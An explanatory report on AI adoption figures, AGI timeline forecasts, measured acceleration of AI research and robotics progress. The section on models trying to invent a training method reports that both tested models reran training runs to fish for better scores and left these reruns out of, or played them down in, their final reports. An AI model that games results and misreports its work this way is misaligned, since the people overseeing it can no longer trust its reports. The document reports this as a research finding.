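METR gives several reasons why an eight-hour horizon wouldn't let AI take over every job. Its tasks come with complete instructions and need no background, so its human completion times are those of a freelancer or new hire. An experienced employee who already knew the project might finish in a fraction of the time. Most jobs also involve other people and unwritten goals. In earlier work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when reviewers judged the whole piece of work than when it was scored automatically.

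The time needed to check the work also matters. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, an agent succeeds with probability p, and checking its attempt takes c hours. If the person redoes every failed attempt from scratch, the expected human time is

c + (1 − p)T

Using the agent saves time only if checking its work takes less than the agent's success rate multiplied by the time the task would take without it. For a three-hour task and OpenAI's 46% success rate, that limit is about 83 minutes. A 20-minute check would bring the expected total time down to just under two hours, while a two-hour check would raise it to more than three and a half.

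Programmers can often check code in seconds by running automatic tests, which helps explain why coding agents caught on first. GPT-6 Astra's faulty experiment was harder to check, because it looked like finished research and a reviewer had to know the method to spot the mistake. An agent with a modest success rate can therefore save much more time where errors are obvious than a more reliable agent saves where errors are well hidden.

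### How many workers and firms use AI

Esposito and Zhang take the 33% and 45% figures from a quarterly survey in which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask employed adults whether they use generative AI for their job. For firms, they use the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. In September 2023, 3.7% of American businesses with employees used AI to produce goods or services, and 10% did in October 2025.

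The next month the Census Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, so a bakery that used a chatbot to write job adverts now counted as using AI. The share of businesses using AI was 17% in November 2025 and 24% by October 2026. Most of the jump from 10% to 17% must come from the new wording, since the old measure had taken two years to rise by six points.

Fitting a logistic curve to each pair of dates gives a rough adoption speed.

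| Measure | Share at two dates | Time from 10% to 90% at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, share of employed adults | 33% in mid-2024, 45% in spring 2026 | 17 years |
| AI, share of firms, old question | 3.7% in September 2023, 10% in October 2025 | 9 years |
| AI, share of firms, new question | 17% in November 2025, 24% in October 2026 | 9 years |
| Internet, share of employed adults | 16% in 1997, 42% in 2001 | 13 years |

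On either version of the Census question alone, AI is spreading through firms more than three times as fast as electric motors spread through American factories. Joining the two series as if the question had never changed would give an estimate of six years and make adoption look a third faster than it is. AI's spread among workers has been slower recently, at about the pace of the internet in the late 1990s or a little below. These estimates, like those for the earlier technologies, assume that everyone eventually adopts.

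Neither series measures how much work AI does. The Census survey counts a firm once whether it has replaced a department's procedures or bought one subscription, and it gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a company with thousands. The share of working hours spent using AI is more informative. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that American workers spent 5.7% of their working hours using generative AI in August 2025, up from 4.1% the previous November. If about 38% of workers used it by then, the share of hours was about a seventh of the share of workers, and the average user spent some six hours of a 40-hour week with it. The estimate is more than a year old, and the share of hours has probably risen since.

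### Is AI spreading faster than the PC and the internet did?

Esposito and Zhang compare AI with electricity, the personal computer and the internet by counting years from each technology's first usable product. For AI, they start with the language model GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. Seven years later, 45% of workers used generative AI. The internet was at 42% six years after its commercial opening in 1995. Computers reached 46% in 1993, sixteen years after the first mass-market PCs. By this measure, workers have adopted AI much faster than the PC and about as fast as the internet.

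The result depends heavily on the starting date. Esposito and Zhang also date each technology's scientific breakthrough and the product that became a mass standard, so the comparison with the PC can start from any of three dates.

| Clock starts at | AI, years to 45% of workers | Computers, years to 46% of workers | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough: AlexNet image recognition, 2012; microprocessor, 1971 | 13.5 | 22 | 1.6 times |
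| First usable product: GPT-2, 2019; first PCs, 1977 | 7 | 16 | 2.2 times |
| Mass standard: ChatGPT, 2022; IBM PC, 1981 | 3.5 | 12 | 3.4 times |

AI is ahead in every row, but its lead doubles from the top row to the bottom. GPT-2 is also a doubtful example of a usable product. OpenAI at first released only a smaller version, and hardly any office could have used it for work, whereas people bought the PCs of 1977 to keep accounts and write letters. ChatGPT is closer to what most people would call a product, and counting from its release makes AI look much faster than the internet as well. The internet's start date is just as debatable. Counted from 1991, when the World Wide Web became public, the internet took ten years to reach 42%, which is slower than AI even when AI is counted from GPT-2.

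Like home internet access before it, ChatGPT had the advantage of running on equipment people already owned. But internet use at work did not keep spreading at its early pace. The share of workers using it there was 42% in both 2001 and 2003.

The comparison is weakest for firms and factories. Esposito and Zhang compare the 24% of firms using AI with the 25% of workers who used a computer in 1984, but a firm can count as an adopter because of a single enthusiastic employee. For electricity, they measure how much of the work the technology did. Eight years after the transmission line from Niagara Falls opened, electric motors supplied about a tenth of factory power. The nearest equivalent for AI is the share of working hours spent using it, which was only 5.7% six years after GPT-2's release. By this stricter measure, AI adoption looks much less exceptional.

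### From asking a chatbot to rebuilding a business

Handing a whole process to agents is more like redesigning a factory around electric motors than asking a chatbot to improve an email once a week. There is much less evidence on how many firms have handed over whole processes than on how many use chatbots occasionally.

Anthropic's records of Claude use give a partial view. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) separates automation, in which the user hands over a task, from augmentation, in which the user works through it with the AI or learns from it. Automation made up about half of use in the chat application and 77% among businesses that connected Claude directly to their own software. The share of chat conversations in which users handed over a complete task rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months. These figures come from a company that sells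 AI, and they cover customers who had already chosen it. They also describe tasks, many of them small coding jobs, so a high automation share doesn't show that a business has reorganised.

Appel and colleagues concluded that what Claude could do mattered more to these businesses than price, because the tasks they gave it most often tended to cost more than the ones they gave it rarely. Better models should therefore speed up adoption. But complex tasks also needed a lot of background information, and many firms keep theirs in old databases, scattered documents and employees' heads. An agent that settles insurance claims, for example, needs the policy, the customer's past letters and the unwritten rules about when to make an exception. Appel and colleagues expect that some firms will have to modernise their data and reorganise, at considerable cost, to collect such information. A more capable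 model doesn't remove that expense, although agents may help with the work.

OpenAI has gone about as far as any employer in adopting AI agents. Udinmwen reports that some of its researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. Even a researcher paid $1 million a year costs about $4,000 per working day, so at that extreme the company spends several times as much on the agents as on the person directing them. Few other employers have OpenAI's combination of the best models, staff who know how to use them, and work that computers can often check. OpenAI still describes people as central to developing AI.

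## When do forecasters expect artificial general intelligence?

Forecasts of AGI by people who have studied the question closely run from 2027 to the 2050s. At the early end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. At the late end, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave 2050 as the date for AGI when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the panel in April and May 2026 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

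Google DeepMind's founders are nearer the early end of the range of forecasts. Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (2026). Legg gives a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). AI researchers as a group have been more cautious. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 of them, conducted in late 2023 for the research group AI Impacts.

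| Who, and when they answered | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| The same | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg, November 2026 | AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain | 2028 or 2029 |
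| AI researchers, late 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2047 |
| Panel's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI that outperforms strong professionals in every desk job | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Panel's experts, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

The panel's definition of AGI is the most exact. It requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute asked when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

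The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On that assumption, they gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance doesn't pass 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the medians come from separate questions.

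Legg's definition requires much less, since a system needs only typical human ability and doesn't have to beat skilled professionals at their own jobs. His forecast also predates the latest models. In 2011 he already put his mean date for human-level AI at 2028. Hassabis sets the highest standard. One test he has proposed is whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hardly any physicist of the time could have done that, so Hassabis's forecast is bolder than Legg's even though his date is a little later.

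### Turning a coding speedup into a date

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes far more capable than people. When they published it, Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. The median can be later than the most likely year because AGI could arrive decades after that year but only a year or two before it.

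The group's forecasts start from an easier milestone, the "automated coder", which is AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change mainly to METR's time horizons, which were growing faster than the group had thought. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

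Nobody knows what time horizon would be enough. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore turned to a different measure, which is how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. A speedup of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so AI's contribution is the excess over 1. The simplest version of the model assumes that this excess grows exponentially:

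months to wait = D × log2((speedup needed − 1)/(speedup now − 1))

Here D is the number of months in which the excess doubles. Kokotajlo estimated a speedup of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and a speedup of 20x for an automated coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which is log2 19 = 4.25 doublings and takes about 21 months, until May 2028. If the excess doubles every 10 months instead, it takes about 42 months, until early 2030.

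| Speedup now | Doubling time of the excess | Speedup needed | Wait | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 10 months | 20x | 42 months | Early 2030 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 months | May 2029 |

The speedup needed is a guess, but raising it from 20x to 32x, the median in the group's full model, delays the forecast date by only four months. This is the method's main advantage over using time horizons, where a similar guess could move the date much further.

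The doubling time matters far more, and the evidence for it is weak. Anthropic's surveys of its own employees suggest that the speedup rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the part of the speedup above 1x doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model was ahead of the long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because he deferred to other researchers who thought growth was slower.

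People are also poor judges of how much faster AI makes them. METR measured speedups of only 1.04x to 1.2x in a study of programmers, though it thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. If employees exaggerate the part of their speedup above 1x by the same proportion in every survey, the doubling time is still right and only the starting point is wrong. In the last row of the table, starting from 1.2x makes the projected date about a year later.

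The model also covers only programming. A superhuman AI researcher would also need to be good at judging which experiments are worth running. AI researchers call this "research taste", and there is much less data on it than on coding.

### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By 10 November, all of the update's authors thought one would probably arrive in 2027. The biggest reason was a report METR had published five days earlier.

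METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for the assessment, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing.

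The estimate is based largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports results from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

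METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025. Better methods can speed up progress even without AI helping to do the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), for instance, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

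Much of METR's evidence is secret. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment, and they have some reasons to do so. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

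The public data are weaker than the headline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone would fit a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress otherwise. Only the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. ("RSI" in the title stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

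Lifland and colleagues translate METR's figures into an AI-driven speedup of 1.7x. The arithmetic is simple if AI gets credit for 80% of the excess over the old rate:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Even the most aggressive version of their August model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup of 1.7x or more by November. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. But if total acceleration is 1.4, the figure that includes other companies' models, the same arithmetic gives a speedup of 1.32x. That is just above the top of Greenblatt's range and would justify a much smaller change in forecast dates.

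The November forecast combines several extrapolations:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7x speedup now | February 2027 |
| Recent progress in research taste, continued without further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks, continued | Late 2027 |
| Employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, continued exponentially | Mid-2028 |

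These four forecasts agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because they draw heavily on data from one company and each assumes that a recent trend will continue. The full model gives the earliest date because it also assumes that automated research will speed itself up. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion.

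Others who accept METR's findings are less sure about 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the secret evidence either.

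Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is roughly a doubling of the earlier rate of progress, provided that AI could plausibly have caused the doubling. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has.

### Models that tried to invent a training method

Speeding up human researchers is easier than replacing them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested for Epoch AI whether AI could do the researchers' work itself. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips, cut them off from the internet, and told them to invent a new method for the later stages of training a model. Owen and Bye compared the results with a method from a recent paper by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither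 AI had seen the paper.

Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

Both models' reports exaggerated the results. When the models made little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model), but its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing. GPT-5.6 Sol's report didn't mention its reruns at all. A human researcher would therefore have to check every result.

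Newer models didn't solve the task either, although their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the human method. Fable 5.1 tried this too but gave up after several failed experiments. The models therefore had difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

This test doesn't contradict METR's estimate. Suppose that agents do half of the work in a research project instantly and the other half takes as long as before. The project then goes twice as fast even if no agent has a single original idea. In general, if agents take over a share f of the time and make it negligible, the speedup is

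1/(1 − f)

A 2x speedup requires f to be 50%, but 10x requires 90% and 20x requires 95%. Each further gain must come from work that agents couldn't do before, such as choosing a promising experiment or noticing that a result is wrong. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

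Epoch AI tested one method, and its main comparison used models that were out of date when the results appeared. Owen and Bye note that recent models would score far better than those of a year earlier. The result is still good evidence that the best public models in mid-2026 were well short of a superhuman AI researcher. It is weaker evidence about the end of 2027. If the skills needed improve as fast as coding did in Kokotajlo's estimate, they will have gone through more than three doublings by then, counting from the summer when Epoch's models were new.

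### Who has been too slow and who too fast

Most forecasters have recently underestimated progress in AI capability. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies expected progress somewhat too early, and advances they predicted in six months typically took six to eighteen.

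Todd's own forecasts were among the faster ones. In August 2025 he expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Forecasters made their largest error in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward. The median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that an OpenAI system seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

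The 2025 AI Digest survey allows a fairer test because Epoch AI and its partners scored every question, rather than a selection chosen afterwards. The 421 participants made forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Result | Forecasters were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
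| Fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too fast |

The forecasters in this survey were unusual in that most had no more than a few years' experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They predicted capability well but underestimated revenue by almost half. A good record also didn't guarantee accurate forecasts later. Cotra came third in this survey, but her time-horizon forecast for 2026 soon looked too low.

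AI progress has been somewhat slower than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to 75%. By August the group's estimate was 70% to 90%. Revenue, however, has exceeded the prediction. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

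This record is only moderate evidence for early capability dates. Todd covers a period of rapid progress, and in any such period the boldest forecasters look best. Most of the questions also concern tests that a computer can score, whereas self-driving cars had to work on real roads, and company leaders expected them far too early.

Short-term accuracy is also weak evidence of who is right about AGI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform workers by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. Forecasters can agree on next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what those scores imply for AGI. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI will take decades more work because he thinks benchmark scores, even if they keep rising, are a poor guide to how close it is. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, similarly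 said that models were becoming more impressive at the rate optimists predicted, but more useful only at the slower rate sceptics predicted. The growth in AI companies' revenue is evidence that models are becoming useful faster than that, although it started from a small base.

### Why careful forecasters differ by more than twenty years

Different definitions explain only part of the gap. A superhuman AI researcher is a narrower achievement than AGI, so it should come first. But the AI Futures Project's broader milestone requires AI to beat *top* experts at virtually all tasks. This demands more skill than the panel's definition, which only requires AI to beat professionals at the 90th percentile. The group gives its broader milestone a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the panel's answers imply a 20% chance that AI will meet the lower skill standard by 2039.

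Some definitions of AGI greatly affect the forecast. Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has a well-known AGI question that requires a system to pass a long conversation test and several exams, and to assemble a model car from written instructions. An AI that could do every desk job would fail without a capable robot to build the car. Users' median forecast was about 2031 at the end of 2024, long before this year's advances.

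Forecasts can differ by decades depending on how the question is worded, even when the achievement is the same. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do all the tasks can do all the occupations, and the two dates should be nearly the same. The 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled view and reacted to what each question brought to mind. The question about occupations, for example, may have made them think of surgeons and plumbers.

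The panel's wording also pushes its date later. A system has to be commercially available at a limited cost, and several hundred people who disagree about AI then have to reach a majority view. The AI Futures Project asks only when the technology will exist, and assumes that nobody deliberately slows its development. If governments or companies do, the group's dates could be wrong even if its reasoning is sound.

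The forecasters also differ in who they are and when they answered. People who join a group devoted to forecasting rapid AI progress probably expected it before joining. The panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, and has less reason to lean one way. But it answered half a year before METR's report, and some of its forecasts now look too slow. The median expert expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2028. If the 80% time horizon has kept doubling at its recent pace, it passed eight hours this autumn.

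Panel participants who had also answered in summer 2025 raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 over the following nine months, with superforecasters raising theirs more than experts did. A new survey would therefore probably give a date for AGI earlier than 2050, though perhaps not much earlier, since most participants changed their impact estimates only slightly.

The most important disagreement is about what happens once AI does much of the research on AI. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone agrees AGI would take 20 more years at the pace of progress in 2024 and early 2025.

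- **No lasting acceleration.** If the pace falls back to that level, AGI arrives in 2046.
- **A steady doubling.** If progress stays at twice the old pace, as METR estimates for Anthropic now, AGI arrives in 2036.
- **Compounding.** If the pace is now twice the old one and doubles again every year, the progress made in T years is 2(2^T − 1)/ln 2 years' worth at the old pace. That reaches 20 when T is about 3, so AGI arrives around the end of 2029.

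People who agree on what AGI is and how much progress it still requires can therefore give dates that differ by almost the whole published range, only because they disagree about this feedback.

AI progress may compound, because better AI makes better research assistants, which help to build better AI sooner. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although its analysis of bottlenecks is among the material that Anthropic removed. But experiments need chips and electricity, which AI can't supply as quickly as it supplies ideas. The easiest improvements may also come first. And some skills can improve only with data from real work, such as how a negotiation turned out or whether a building plan worked on site.

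The two sides predict different results for the next measurement. If METR's ratio is still about 2 in late 2027, the speedup isn't compounding at the rate assumed here. A ratio near 4 would fit the third case. But Anthropic's models already score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks used for the estimate, so METR would need harder tests to distinguish between these outcomes.

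## Will the three technologies arrive together?

The three technologies will probably not arrive together. AI agents already do some office work, self-driving vehicles are spreading city by city, and robots that could take over most manual jobs are further off. AGI could shorten the gaps between them, but its usual definitions cover only cognitive work, so what happens to the jobs of cooks and builders depends on how soon capable robots follow.

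Whether the three technologies arrive together matters most to people who have to change jobs. A driver who loses work to robotaxis can move to an office job only if offices are still hiring, as they were when American telephone operators lost their jobs to automation. If AI agents are shrinking office work in the same years, the driver will be competing with former clerks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that people with up to a year's experience made up 7% of new hires at the 15 top technology companies, down from 15% in 2023. The median expert expected the share to stay near 7% until 2040. Few drivers would have applied to these companies, so the figures are only weak evidence about hiring in ordinary offices.

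### Combining separate forecasts

Suppose, purely for illustration, that by some date there is an 80% chance that agents do a large share of office work, a 70% chance that self-driving vehicles provide a large share of road trips, and a 50% chance that AGI exists. If the three are independent, so that the success of one says nothing about the others, we multiply the chances:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28

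The chance that all three arrive can't exceed 50%, because AGI alone has only that chance. It would reach 50% if every future with AGI also had the other two. It could also be zero, because the chances of failure are 20%, 30% and 50%, which add up to 100%, so exactly one technology could fail in every future.

If the three technologies depend on a common cause, the chance that all three arrive is between 28% and 50%. Suppose there is an even chance that computing power and investment keep growing fast. If they do, the technologies have a 95%, 90% and 80% chance of arriving, and if they don't, the chances are 65%, 50% and 20%. These average out to the original 80%, 70% and 50%, but the chance of all three arriving is 37%.

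| How the three are linked | All three arrive | None arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 28% | 3% |
| Common cause, as in the example | 37% | 7% |
| As closely as possible | 50% | 20% |

Common causes make it more likely both that all three technologies arrive and that none do. Even if all three exist by 2040, they could have arrived twelve years apart, giving a displaced driver time to retrain and work in an office for a decade.

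### What the technologies share

The strongest link is in the learning methods. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that most leading robot controllers now start from a model already trained on large collections of text, images or video. Engineers then train it further on examples of the task. Better general models should therefore lead to better robots, and all these models are trained on similar chips.

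Investors also tend to back or abandon these technologies together. Robotics had long seemed a bad bet in Silicon Valley until AI's commercial success revived interest in humanoid robots, according to Fortune (2025). Funding for humanoids rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025, according to State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids*. Waymo alone raised more than five times as much this February. If investors lost faith in AI, robotaxi companies, robot makers and AI laboratories would all struggle to raise money.

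Other obstacles affect only one technology. California's ban on Waymo using its freeways, for example, did not affect coding agents. Agents and AGI are closely linked, since AI that can do nearly all cognitive work can also do an agent's work. If the arrival of AGI guaranteed agents but had no effect on self-driving cars, the chance of all three in the example would be 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%. The chance could be much higher only if AGI also sped up physical automation.

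### How AGI could bring robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argued in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that an AI-driven industrial transition would happen in three stages. At first, AI would design better machines, reorganise factories and direct human workers on the shop floor, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots would take over the manual work and build more robots, doubling their number about once a year. Finally, AI would develop manufacturing at the molecular scale, and the doubling time would fall much further.

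Binder (2026) makes a more detailed case for the robot stage in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because remote jobs include animation and mechanical engineering, which require a good grasp of space and physics. Industrial robots lacked the ability to see and think, but the machinery is already good enough, because people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s.

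Binder uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to estimate how fast the industries could grow together if they put all their output into expansion. With robots doing the work, they could double in size roughly every year, or in somewhat less than two years once construction delays are included. The calculation assumes 2017 production methods and no new science. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four fifths of output and because there would be no workers to staff extra factories. An automated economy that reinvested only half of its output would still double every 20 months.

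This pace applies only to industries that robots already run. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects total production to take several years to double and electricity generation to take about four years. Until then, investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, and factories might well employ more people than now, which would help some displaced office workers for a while.

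Binder also calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour. Current robots would take much longer. A humanoid robot made by the company Figure sorted packages at about a quarter of the speed of an average worker, and Figure's latest model costs about $130,000. At that speed, a robot working 20 hours a day would replace five hours of human work, worth $150, and would take about 2.4 years to pay for itself, not counting repairs.

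The growth rate depends on robots being able to do nearly every job in the chain, from mining to assembly. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because people freed from the other tasks could move to the remaining one. But those people would need the right skills and would have to live in the right places. Most American factory workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports had not moved into another industry even many years later.

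### What robots can do now

In February 2026 Rivière and Denain found robots in commercial use for delivering food, inspecting underwater cables and moving goods around warehouses. Handling objects takes more precision, since a robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room but not when it picks up a glass. That work was still mostly confined to the laboratory, except for simple jobs in controlled places. For example, one company's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial customers in three months, and 99% passed inspection. No robot had assembled flat-pack furniture or made a pasta dish or a salad.

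Robots have particular trouble doing a familiar task with new objects or in a new place. Language models learned from existing text, but there is no comparable record of physical movements, such as how hard a cook grips an egg. According to the chapter *Robotics* in *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review* (2026), the speed of progress will probably depend partly on high-quality training data. Companies usually collect this data by having people steer robots by hand.

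Robots are improving quickly from this low level. The BEHAVIOR Challenge is a yearly contest in which a simulated robot does household tasks, such as cooking a meal, after training on recorded demonstrations. This year's recordings cover 100 tasks and last 1,950 hours, about one person's working year. The team that won in 2025 completed 12.4% of its attempts. In 2026 it completed 27.3%, on a set with twice as many tasks, and still finished ninth. The team describes its 2026 entry in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026).

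Their most striking result came from putting GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, in charge of the robot on 14 tasks where their own trained controller was weak. On a scale from 0 to 1, Astra scored 0.64, against 0.11 for the controller. Astra had practised each task beforehand and written notes for itself. During the last two days of practice, it succeeded on 8 of 17 first attempts in layouts it hadn't seen, which is the kind of transfer robots have lacked.

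This supports Binder's view that general intelligence can be applied to physical work, though the test conditions favoured Astra. The team chose the 14 tasks partly because Astra had done better on them in trials. The simulation also paused whenever Astra was thinking, so an attempt took about 17 times as long as it would have in real time. At that speed, food would burn in a real kitchen. Each attempt also cost tens of dollars.

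Speed is an even greater problem for robots on legs. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested language models on several robots at Anthropic. Keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 adjustments a second, and the models managed fewer than one every two seconds. They did much better when they supervised a separate, faster controller. Some could also train a controller that got a simulated four-legged robot to its feet, but none could do this for a humanoid. When the models moved a robot arm directly, they completed at most 5.5% of tasks, although newer models got further before failing.

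Errors also add up over a long task. If clearing a table takes 20 movements and a robot gets each one right 95% of the time, it finishes without a mistake only 36% of the time. At 99% per movement, that rises to 82%. Some mistakes are also dangerous, because a real robot that falls over could land on a child. Astra's simulated robot kept falling over on longer drives until the team limited it to 20 cm a second.

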